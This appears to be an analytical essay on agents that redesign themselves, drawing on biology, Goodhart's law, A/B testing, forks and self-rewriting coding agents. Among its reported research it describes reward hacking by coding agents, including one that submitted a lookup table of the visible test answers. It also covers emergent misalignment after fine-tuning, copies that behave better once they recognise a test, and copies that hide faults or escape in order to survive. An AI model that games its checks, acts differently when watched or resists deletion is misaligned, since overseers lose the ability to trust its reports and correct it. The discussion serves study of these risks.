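Which genes a cell can lose also depends on its environment. This genome is minimal for a nutrient-rich laboratory medium, and *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* notes that the necessary genes may change in other environments.

A computational analysis has since proposed functions for 66 of the 149 unknown genes, according to *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism*, and 24 of those 66 may move substances across the cell membrane. Later work put the share of protein-coding genes with no known function at about 15% and predicted a function for about a quarter of those. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, recommend asking, as an engineer would, which functions a cell must have and then looking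 for the genes that could provide them. This kind of reasoning works better on a short list of genes that matter, which biologists got by trial and error. An agent redesigning itself could also alternate between trial and error and reasoning about the functions it needs.

### A narrow change to a mind

The clearest example in AI of a narrow change with broad effects is from 2025. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. When the researchers then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of its answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, and some included the claim that AI should enslave humans. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

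In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad effect did not appear. In the original version, the model had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant would write such code without being asked. An agent that inspected only the code in the training examples, and not what the examples implied about their author, would have missed the difference.

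Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later reported in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions bringing out much more of it than others. They could use the model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. They also tried several training schedules but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

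Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence that people failed to foresee a side effect than that they couldn't have. Since 2025, any developer has been able to look for this side effect, and Chen and colleagues' best method predicted failures of this general kind fairly well. But the method relied partly on records of past fine-tuning runs, which would help less with a change unlike any in the records.

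### Asking why the change hasn't happened already

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) discuss when people can hope to improve a system they don't understand. They suggest a question for anyone who wants to enhance the human body, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, why hasn't evolution already made it? Someone who has no answer should suspect that the change has a drawback they haven't noticed. They describe three kinds of good answer.

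*Changed tradeoffs* means that the system suited conditions that no longer hold. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. When food was scarce, extra mental energy would have been hard to supply, but many people today would be happy to burn the calories. A drug that reduces the need for sleep is harder to justify this way, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists don't fully understand what else it does.

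*Value discordance* means that evolution selected for reproduction rather than for what people value, so it did not necessarily make them as happy as they would like to be. Changing people to be happier might reduce their reproductive success, and they might reasonably accept that.

*Evolutionary restrictions* are things that evolution could not do or has not had time to do. No organism could grow a titanium skeleton. Evolution can also get stuck on a local peak, and the human appendix may be an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so evolution cannot shrink it away gradually, while a surgeon can remove it in one operation. Other improvements spread slowly. A gene of one common type that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

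The firm can ask the same question about its training. If its builders gave it free server time during training, the games cost nothing then but 2% of the budget now, so the tradeoff has changed and deleting them looks reasonable. If training penalised every wasted second and the games survived anyway, the firm should suspect that they do something useful. Value discordance may also apply, because its builders rewarded good routes, while the firm now needs to stay in business.

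The challenge deserves more weight the more thoroughly some earlier process optimised the system. Human bodies have undergone selection for a very long time and a newly trained agent for far less, so the agent's oddities are more likely to be accidents. But as an agent keeps editing itself towards fitness, there are fewer good answers to the challenge. Its earlier edits will already have corrected the outdated tradeoffs, and value discordance disappears once the agent has the same aim as the process that shaped it. An agent late in its redesign should therefore be more suspicious of an apparently free improvement than it was at the start.

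### Modularity

The main reply to these difficulties is that a system needn't be so entangled. Engineers divide machines into modules, which are groups of parts that interact a lot with each other and little with anything else. If the firm's parts are arranged this way, the firm can change one module without predicting the effect on the whole.

In Fisher's model, modules are valuable when the agent knows which one is at fault. Suppose the 10,000 traits fall into 100 modules of 100 traits, and no change affects traits outside its own module. If every module is equally far from its optimum, a random change of a given size is no more likely to help than it would be without modules. If all of the distance lies in one module and the agent edits only that one, a random change of 10% of the distance has a 0.31 probability of helping, compared with 3 in 10 million without modules.

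Separate scores for each module also help, because the agent can then try one change in every module at once and keep those that work. This gets it halfway to the optimum in about 340 rounds instead of 34,000. The advantage shrinks as a module improves. In a version of Fisher's model in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, each mutation affects only one module, and fewer mutations improve a module as it gets closer to its optimum.

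On landscapes like Kaznatcheev's, an agent benefits greatly from knowing which parts interact. Kaznatcheev and Volgering's eight-part groups have few connections between them, yet climbing one step at a time still takes exponentially long. Other algorithms can find the best design efficiently on such sparsely connected landscapes, because they use a description of the connections to work out good combinations and don't have to follow an uphill path. An agent that can only test designs can't do this. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* cites a proof that finding even a local peak by testing alone can take on the order of 2^(*n*/2) × √*n* tests for *n* parts, or about 10 billion billion tests for 120 parts.

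Search is also easier when dependencies run in only one direction. If the best setting for each part depends only on parts earlier in some order, the agent can settle the parts in that order. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024) show in *When is local search both effective and efficient?* that an agent that picks improvements at random reaches the peak of such landscapes quickly. An agent that always picks the largest improvement can take exponentially long. A firm under pressure to show the biggest possible gain each quarter might therefore climb more slowly than a less demanding rival.

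The minimal cell gives mixed evidence on how modular real systems are. Venter's group divided the genome into eight segments and minimised each one separately, which made the search manageable. The assembled cell grew slowly and in odd shapes, and an alternative design for one segment restored the normal shape. Even in software, which is designed in modules, programmers still break one feature while changing another.

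Modules can also have conflicting aims, particularly if they come from different suppliers, as in Bostrom's scenario of uploads. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* extends Fisher's model to two parties that pull a single trait towards different optima. In the model, the traits they agree on also end up away from their best values, and the total misfit grows roughly with the square root of the number of traits.

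A deeper objection is that somebody has to find the modular design. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines several theories in which minds make good decisions easily because they have the right structure built in. It proves that no algorithm can reliably find the right structure in a feasible time, so these theories only move the difficulty from the mind to the process that shapes it. Like Kaznatcheev's results, this rules out a method that always works, but not one that works for a particular firm. An agent could also give up some performance to make itself more modular, and so easier to understand and edit later.

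Under the break-even rule, the location of the games matters a lot. If they run in a separate program that only reads from the route planner, the firm can be well over 84% sure that deleting them will not damage the deliveries. But the games began as a by-product of training, so they probably share much of their machinery with the route planning, in the same network. The firm would then have to separate the two before it could delete the games.

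## Measures of fitness that fail when optimised

Suppose the firm has separated its games from its route planning and deleted the games. It still needs to find out whether the deletion made it fitter, but it can't observe this directly. Fitness is an average over many possible futures, only one of which will happen. It is also relative, so a firm whose income rises by 2% while its rivals' incomes rise by 5% is falling behind. And it depends partly on successors that don't exist yet and may also edit themselves.

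Waiting for evidence wouldn't help much. If the firm's income fluctuates by about 10% a year for reasons unrelated to the games, the firm would need about a hundred years of accounts to tell a 2% gain from luck, even if it knew exactly what it would have earned on average with the games. So it has to judge the edit by a proxy for fitness.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control, an observation now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

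### Noise and the inflated winner

Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. An edit can score highly because it is good or because the error raised its score, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring edit is partly selecting for error. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this affects every inexact measure.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let *G* be an edit's true gain, *N* the noise, and *M* = *G* + *N* the measured gain, where *G* and *N* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The aim is to find the number *b* for which *bM* is the best estimate of *G*. The leftover part, *G* − *bM*, should then be uncorrelated with *M*. Since the noise is independent of the true gain, the covariance of *G* and *M* is just var(*G*), and the covariance of the leftover part with *M* is var(*G*) − *b*(var(*G*) + var(*N*)). Setting this to zero gives

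expected true gain = *M* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*N*))

(With normal distributions, uncorrelated quantities like these are also independent, so *M* gives no further information about *G*.) If the two variances are equal, on average half of any measured gain is not real.

Now suppose the firm tests 100 edits and installs the one with the highest score. The true effects of the edits have a standard deviation of 1% of income. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives these results:

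| Standard deviation of the noise | Share of measured gain that is real | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 10% | 7.9% | 0.8% |

As a test gets noisier, the winner's score rises and its true value falls. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem for people who rank options by estimated value. The problem occurs even when all the options are equally good. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the winner's estimate is then too high by about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with thirty.

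*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because an agent can correct its estimates with the formula. But the correction doesn't change which edit wins if the noise is the same for all of them. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIDE², an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. One rewrite added a rule, meant to guard against lucky high scores, that penalised each candidate solution by its distance from the median of the top candidates. The penalty left the candidates in the same order, so it never changed the agent's choice.

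The correction matters when the agent decides whether to install the winner. If installation costs 2% of income, the agent should not install an edit that measures 3.5% but is really worth 1.8%. The correction also matters when some tests are noisier than others. An edit that measures 3% with 1% noise is worth 1.5%, but one that measures 4% with 2% noise is worth only 0.8%.

Assuming that edits do nothing on average is optimistic if the firm's parts depend heavily on each other. If the average edit lowers income by 2% and the variances are equal, the edit with the best measured result out of 100 appears to raise income by about 1.5% but actually lowers it by about 0.2%.

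When noise is normally distributed, searching harder still helps. The winner's true gain rises from 1.1% with 10 edits to 2.7% with 10,000. So *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* reasonably questions whether the original law was about this effect at all. But noise isn't always normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true gains, a higher score among the top scores goes with a *lower* true value.

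A cruder example shows how testing more edits can lead to a worse choice. Suppose one test in a hundred is faulty and reports a 50% gain whatever the edit did. With 10 edits, the true gain of the top-scoring edit averages about 1%. With 100 edits it falls to about 0.65%, because the top-scoring edit is now usually one with a faulty test, and with 1,000 it is close to zero.

To use the formula, the firm also has to know how large the noise is. It can test the same version several times and see how much the scores vary, but this catches only errors that change from one test to the next. If deleting the games raises quarterly profit but does damage ten years later, every repeat of the quarterly test will give the same wrong answer.

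### Proxies that stop tracking fitness

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Suppose the firm has always kept its servers busy 50% to 70% of the time and has found that busier servers mean higher profits and only slightly slower replies to customers. It then edits itself to run them at 99%. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the servers are busy. Going from 50% to 70% raises the wait from 1 unit to 2.3. A straight line through those two points predicts about 4 units at 99%, but the formula gives 99.

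Here the relationship stayed the same throughout, but the firm's model of it was too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a change of regime, where the relationship itself is different at the extremes. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the behaviour changes sharply and past data give little warning.

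*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an agent changes something that correlated with success but didn't cause it. The firm's records might show that it does best in the quarters when it plays the fewest games. This could be because a rush of orders brings in money and leaves little server time for games, in which case deleting the games won't bring in orders. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may learn to favour length, and a model selected with it may produce longer answers that are no better. The most direct version is to edit the measure itself, as when a firm that can rewrite its accounting code reports whatever profit it likes.

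*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other agents with their own goals. Suppose the firm buys a new route planner, as Bostrom's uploads buy mental modules, and chooses whichever one does best on its test routes. A supplier who learns the routes can sell it a planner that has memorised them. Rivals can also exploit a proxy they know about. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, which may not be true, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

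An agent that knew exactly how its edits, measurements and fitness were related could in principle avoid all of these errors, but it would also have little need for a proxy. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* argues that Goodhart problems come only from ignorance and limited computation.

### Coding agents and hidden tests

Researchers can measure how far a proxy misleads an agent by letting the agent optimise for one test and then scoring the result on another it has never seen. Bingchen Zhao, Dhruv Srikanth and two colleagues at Weco AI, a company that builds coding agents, did this in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026). Despite the title, the agents improved code that the researchers gave them rather than their own.

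The tasks were 43 GPU kernels from KernelBench and ten optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing, from ALE-Bench. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip. The agent saw how fast each kernel ran by itself, and the hidden test measured whether the kernel sped up the training of a whole model. For the optimisation problems, the agent saw its score on a few cases, and the hidden test used the full set. Three models from late 2025 worked on each task for 100 steps, three times in each set-up.

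In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. In the kernel search, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. This fits the researchers' suggestion that agents find most of the real improvements early and that later steps increasingly exploit the proxy.

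The researchers call all these cases "reward hacking", which makes them sound more deliberate than many of them probably were. A faster kernel that makes up a tiny part of the training time can leave the total unchanged, and it would still count as a hack. Whether the agent cheated matters less for self-redesign, because installing a useless edit wastes its effort either way.

The researchers also had the agents review their own work for signs of reward hacking and fed any warning into later steps. The results were mixed:

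| When the agent reviewed its work | Hacking rate, KernelBench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, after 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At random, after 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At random, after 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should work when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't, so some of the differences are probably noise. Choosing the 15% setting because it did well here would mean relying on a result that chance has probably inflated. Reviewing after each new best score had the lowest rate on one set of tasks and the highest on the other, so these results are a poor basis for relying on self-criticism.

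*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, has 30 larger programming tasks. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. It wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a lookup table containing the answers to the visible tests. The search kept this table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

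Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote parts that worked separately but failed when combined, such as a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the best model still had one.

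### Whether competition corrects bad proxies

One reply is that bad proxies don't matter much in the long run, because agents that follow them lose to agents that follow better ones. A firm can fool itself with test scores, but it still needs revenue to pay for its servers. The reply is right about mistakes that show up quickly. If deleting the games ruins next week's deliveries, customers will leave, and firms that kept their games will take over the business.

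A mistake that takes longer to do harm can spread through a market first. Suppose half the firms in a market have deleted their games, and with each generation of copies they gain 2% on the other half. Once a decade, a flood closes so many roads that only firms with games can cope. If firms copy themselves once a year, 45% still have games when the flood comes. That share falls to 8.5% if they copy themselves once a month, and to about 3 in 100,000 if they do so once a week, in which case a market of a thousand firms probably has no firm with games left to take over.

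As in Alexander's story of the solar flare, selection can act on a proxy for a long time before a rare event corrects it. Digital agents might copy themselves in days, but that would not make floods more frequent, so selection would act on the proxy for more generations between corrections. Bad proxies therefore do not protect slack, since a firm that follows its quarterly accounts will delete the games whether or not they are useful.

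AIDE² gives some evidence that selecting by a better measure can correct a worse one. Each version of the agent saw only public scores while it worked, but the system chose between versions by hidden scores. Over an eight-day run, Srikanth and colleagues found that reward hacking on a separate set of kernel tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although the selection process did not measure it. The drop was from about 21 to 12 of 38 cases in a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The system also had hidden scores for every working version before the next rewrite, which is much faster feedback than a firm gets about its fitness.

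Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites caused the drop. One candidate is an instruction, added during the run, reminding the model that it would be scored on hidden data. The final version also repaired a scoring script that crashed on every case whenever a single case failed. The unplanned changes in this run were welcome, but selection for a score can also introduce unwanted traits that nobody is measuring, like the side effects Hunter and colleagues found in fine-tuning. Srikanth and colleagues also warn that a single noisy comparison can derail the search, because a rewrite that wins by luck becomes the version that later rewrites build on.

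## Testing changes on copies of oneself

The firm would need a century of accounts to see a 2% gain because its income varies so much from one year to the next. A digital agent can avoid some of this by running two versions of itself at the same time, so that a good or bad year affects both. A fork is a running copy that an agent makes in order to try a change on it. The firm could use one like this:

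1. It saves its current state and starts a fork from it.
2. It deletes the games from the fork.
3. It gives the fork and an unedited copy the same kind of delivery orders.
4. It compares them on a fitness proxy, such as the share of parcels that arrive on time.
5. It adopts the edit if the fork did better, and otherwise discards the fork.

The firm doesn't have to know what the games do. Because the fork starts out identical to the original, any difference in their results comes from the edit or from chance. The firm therefore doesn't need the large groups that doctors use to even out differences between patients.

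### The idea in writing on digital minds

This procedure appears in early work on brain emulations, the uploads of Bostrom's scenario. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagined subjecting thousands or millions of copies of an emulation to different training methods or software changes. The best-performing copies would become the template for the next generation, and the experimenters would delete the rest to free computing power. He expected most software changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. Koene (2011) argued that full access to an emulated mind would make gradual, tentative modification possible.

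Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the idea to artificial minds. An agent has to understand its own architecture to know which changes are sensible, and Sotala thought this might be especially hard for uploads. Trying many changes on copies makes up for some of that ignorance. He conceded that some changes could cause unnoticed long-term problems, and suggested testing each copy intensively over a long period.

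The economist Robin Hanson expects less from such experiments. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes people will understand emulated brains too poorly to reorganise them usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. He and Shulman agree that most changes would fail. Whether trial and error can still add up to a redesign depends on how common good changes are and how many resources it takes to recognise one.

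### The price of detecting a small gain

Internet companies have worked out the second of these costs because they constantly run similar comparisons. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and compares the results. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) derives the usual rule for how many users a test needs.

Let *n* be the number of trials of each version, σ² the variance of the results, and δ the smallest effect worth detecting. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). By convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the versions are equally good. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% power), the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. So δ must equal 2.8σ√(2/*n*), which gives

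*n* ≈ 16σ²/δ²

If each trial is a pass or a fail and about half pass, the variance σ² is 0.25, and detecting a change of δ in the pass rate takes *n* = 4/δ² trials of each version. A change of ten percentage points takes 400 trials of each version, one point takes 40,000, and a tenth of a point takes 4 million.

As an edit's effect gets smaller, the gain from it shrinks in proportion, but the cost of testing for it grows with the inverse square of the effect. Suppose a one-point rise in the firm's on-time rate is worth 1% of its annual income, and each test run costs a millionth of that income. A test for a one-point effect then costs 8% of a year's income, which the edit, if it works, pays back in eight years. A test for a tenth of a point costs eight years' income and could never be worth it.

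Even very large companies have trouble measuring small effects. Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of web elements raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three commercial websites with more than 7.1 million users in total. Their best estimate was a gain of 0.21%, and they could not rule out that the true effect was zero.

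### Making the test cheaper

An agent testing forks has some advantages over a website. The formula above assumes that the two versions face different tasks, but a fork and its original can face the same ones. Then only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. If these are a share *q* of all tasks, the test needs about 8*q*/δ² tasks. Suppose the fork succeeds on 3% of tasks where the original fails, and fails on 2% where the original succeeds. The firm can detect this one-point gain with 4,000 shared tasks instead of 40,000 per version.

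The firm also has to control chance to get the full benefit. Many programs make random choices, so the same version can pass a task once and fail it the next time. If every result were a coin flip, using the same tasks for both versions would save nothing. Programs usually produce random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and two versions with the same seed draw the same numbers. With shared seeds, simulated traffic is identical for both versions, and tasks that the edit doesn't affect come out the same. This works less well if the edit adds a random choice early on, because every later draw then shifts by one place.

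The firm can also stop a test as soon as the answer is clear, provided it uses a sequential test. Checking an ordinary test ten times at even intervals raises the rate of false alarms from 5% to about 19%, so sequential tests set stricter thresholds. At the error rates used above, the statistician Abraham Wald's version, developed in the 1940s, needs on average about 37% of the usual number of trials if the edit does nothing, and 63% if it has exactly the effect sought. Kohavi and Chen propose a milder variant for websites that extends only selected experiments, reducing false alarms while adding little running time.

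An agent can avoid even more trials by not requiring statistical significance. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), which uses data from Netflix, points out that the standard test ignores what a right or wrong decision is worth. If the firm can easily undo an edit, it can keep whichever version scores higher. When the true difference is one point, it will pick the better version 81% of the time with 4,000 unpaired trials of each, and 61% of the time with 400. The 40,000 trials are needed to be fairly sure, so an agent that can tolerate mistakes may not need that many. But keeping the higher scorer works well only if edits help about as often as they harm.

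### How often good ideas work

Online experiments also show how often people who know a product well can improve it. Employees had already judged the ideas behind these experiments worth building, yet most of them failed. Kohavi and colleagues collected these success rates from several companies and calculated how many of the apparent successes would be false:

| Company | Ideas that improved the target measure | False share of significant gains at 80% power | False share at 20% power |
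|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

If 100 of 1,000 ideas are good, a test with 80% power detects 80 of them. Of the other 900, 2.5% look like significant improvements by chance, which adds about 22 false gains. Analytics Toolkit's *False Positive Risk in A/B Testing* disputes this formula and the published estimates, and Kohavi and colleagues themselves describe the success rates as ballpark figures.

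More recent numbers are similar. The 2026 paper on rounded corners gives a median success rate of 10%. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* gives about 12% for the two divisions that run roughly 80% of the company's experiments, and Rydberg's *What experiments actually teach you* (2026) repeats that figure. It includes infrastructure changes that nobody expected users to like better, so it somewhat understates how good the ideas were. Success rates are higher in collections of selected tests. In *Squoosh Bench* (2026), the new version won 137 of 318 tests (43%), but these were chosen for a benchmark and are not a sample of everything companies try.

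Dmitriev (2016) reports in a set of slides that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft helped, a third made no detectable difference, and a third made things worse. Experts also cannot reliably predict which ideas will help. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) found that 15 practitioners predicted the results of real A/B tests no better than chance, although they largely agreed with each other. Dooskin's company sells predictions of this kind, so the result needs independent confirmation. But it resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people relied on a shared theory that was wrong.

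Suppose one in ten of the firm's edits raises its on-time rate by a point and the rest do nothing. At 80% power, the firm has to test 12.5 edits for each improvement it finds. If each version is given separate tasks, that takes a million runs, which cost a year's income at the price assumed above. Pairing cuts the number to about 100,000, and adding Wald's sequential test cuts it to about 40,000, or 4% of a year's income. The firm can then recover the cost within about four years.

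Slow improvement of this kind does happen. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search over 18 months together raised the share of visitors who booked by 6%, and the average successful one contributed 0.3%. A newly trained agent might do better at first, because Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge applies less to it. Spotify finds that experiments on a mature product tend to do more harm than good, since a bug is enough to make the product worse and only a very good idea will improve it.

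Small losses are as hard to detect as small gains. If the firm adopts a hundred edits that each lower its income by 0.2%, its income falls by 18% in total, and a test of reasonable size would miss almost every one of the individual losses.

### What a fork cannot reveal

Even a test with unlimited trials measures only what happens under its conditions. Time is one of the hardest conditions to reproduce. Hanson imagines emulations that run a thousand times faster than people. A fork at that speed could work through ten years of orders in under four days. But customers and road traffic wouldn't speed up, so the orders would have to come from a simulation, and the results would be only as good as the simulation's forecast of the next ten years.

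Even a realistic test can miss rare disasters. If a flood closes the roads once a decade on average, the firm has to run the fork for thirty years to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Running thirty forks for a year each doesn't help if they all serve the same city, because they will all see the same flood or none. The firm could stage a flood in its simulator instead, but it would do that only if it suspected that the games help with closed roads. So the firm still needs to know something about itself to choose what to test.

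When an agent tests an edit on a fork, only that fork has changed. Suppose the fork finds a quiet back street that saves five minutes per delivery. The firm adopts the edit, a thousand copies send their vans down the same street, and the vans get stuck. The test correctly measured what the edit does when one copy has it. Similarly, the test measures how the fork does against rivals that haven't yet noticed the change.

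The fork may also know that it is in a test. It has all the original's memories, including how the firm runs tests. If there are 99 test forks for every copy that serves customers, a copy that can't tell which it is should think it 99% likely that it is in a test. Hanson sees an advantage in this uncertainty. His emulations agree to enter simulations they can't distinguish from reality, so one in an unusual situation will suspect a simulation and be especially loyal and reliable. This applies only while they can't tell the difference. If they can, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how they will behave outside it.

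If being tested improves the behaviour of the original and the edited copy by the same amount, comparing them can still be fair. The comparison becomes misleading when the edit changes how the copy responds to being tested. For example, an edit that only made the copy better at recognising tests could make it look more reliable.

### Realism and exposure

The firm can avoid many of these problems by letting the fork serve real customers, but then the fork's mistakes cost money. A common compromise is to give the fork a small share of the work. If it handles 1% of deliveries and loses a tenth of the income from them, the firm loses only 0.1% of its income during the test.

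But the test lasts much longer. A real parcel is delivered only once, so the firm can't try both versions on the same parcel as it can in a simulation. To detect a one-point change, a fork with 1% of the work has to make about 20,000 deliveries, during which the whole firm makes 2 million. With an even split, 80,000 deliveries in total would be enough. The smaller share makes the test 25 times as long but only halves the number of deliveries exposed to the edit, from 40,000 to 20,000.

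Large failures show up much sooner. If the fork's on-time rate drops by ten points, the firm can detect the drop from about 200 of the fork's deliveries. A small live test therefore protects well against disastrous edits but is a slow way to find slight improvements. The firm could use a simulator to choose promising edits and a small live test to catch the ones that go badly wrong.

Forks also create a security risk because each one is a complete copy of the firm, including its secrets. Hanson expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds, partly for this reason. In a live test, rivals can also watch the new version at work and copy it before the firm decides whether to adopt it.

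### Copies with interests of their own

A fork of a simple route planner is just a program, but if the agent has experiences that matter morally, each of the million runs in the earlier example is an episode in somebody's life. Shulman expects many altered emulations to be mentally ill. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think some digital minds might be sentient or have other claims to moral status, but caution that human norms may not always suit them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider the possibility that mass-produced digital minds could have much stronger claims to resources than humans do. If that is right, making forks could raise serious moral problems even when it takes few resources.

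One reply is that the copies might consent to being deleted. Shulman compares deleting an emulation and restoring last night's copy to waking up with no memory of a night out. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer favoured the view that she dies. Hanson likewise expects emulations to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember.

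These comparisons fit an unedited copy better than an edited fork. The fork has a different mind as well as different memories, nobody restores it, and the edit may have changed its attitude to deletion. If the original consented beforehand, it did so on behalf of someone else. The firm could store failed forks instead of deleting them. This should be cheap, since Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive a copy of themselves every five minutes of their own time. But storage doesn't make up for any suffering during the test.

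A copy that wants to survive is also a worse test subject, because it has a reason to hide its faults and, as Shulman notes, to escape. He argues that groups of copies willing to die for their shared aims could experiment more easily and would tend to outcompete groups that are not. If he is right, attachment to one's own survival is one of the traits that competition would remove, partly through testing on copies.

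If the edit changes what the agent values, the two versions may also disagree about which of them won. The original firm likes its games and might count losing them as a harm, while the fork has no interest in them and counts only the extra profit. More trials won't settle that disagreement. The firm can choose the measure and the winner's rights before it makes the fork, or give an unedited copy the authority to reverse the change, as Bostrom suggested for uploads. Both arrangements work only if the new version keeps respecting them, which is hard to check in a test where the fork has no power to break them.

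## Results from coding agents that rewrite themselves

Since 2025, several research groups have built coding agents that change their own code, check the result and build on it. Coding agents are programs in which a language model writes and runs software, and they suit this research because rewriting themselves is also a coding task. In all the experiments below, the agent edits the readable code and prompts of its scaffold, while the underlying language model stays fixed. The firm could use these methods to rewrite its dispatch scripts or add an instruction not to play games, but not to remove the games from the network that also plans its routes.

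### From proofs to tests

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an earlier version of the idea behind these agents, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, initial code, known properties of its environment, and utility function, such as expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. While one part of the program works, another searches for a proof that switching to some new code now would give higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. If it finds one, the program makes the switch, which can replace even the part that searches for proofs.

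If the Gödel machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. It therefore accepts a good rewrite only if waiting for a better one would be worse. Schmidhuber proves that this keeps the machine from getting stuck at a local optimum, as far as can be proved from its axioms. In terms of the break-even rule, the machine needs a proof that the expected gain exceeds the expected loss plus all the resources used, including the time it spends on proofs.

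The machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, either because no proof exists (rich formal systems always contain true statements they cannot prove) or because it runs out of time or memory. In practice this would rule out almost every improvement. Even the benefit of giving a coding agent a tool for running tests is hard to prove, because a tool that works well in one set-up may confuse an agent in another (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*). The firm would have to prove a theorem about its customers and the roads before it could delete its games. Later systems therefore tested changes instead of requiring proof.

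### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with a single agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them completely. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
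3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests this child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where α is the share of test tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has rarely built on. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.047, about the same as an agent that solves 50% and already has nine.

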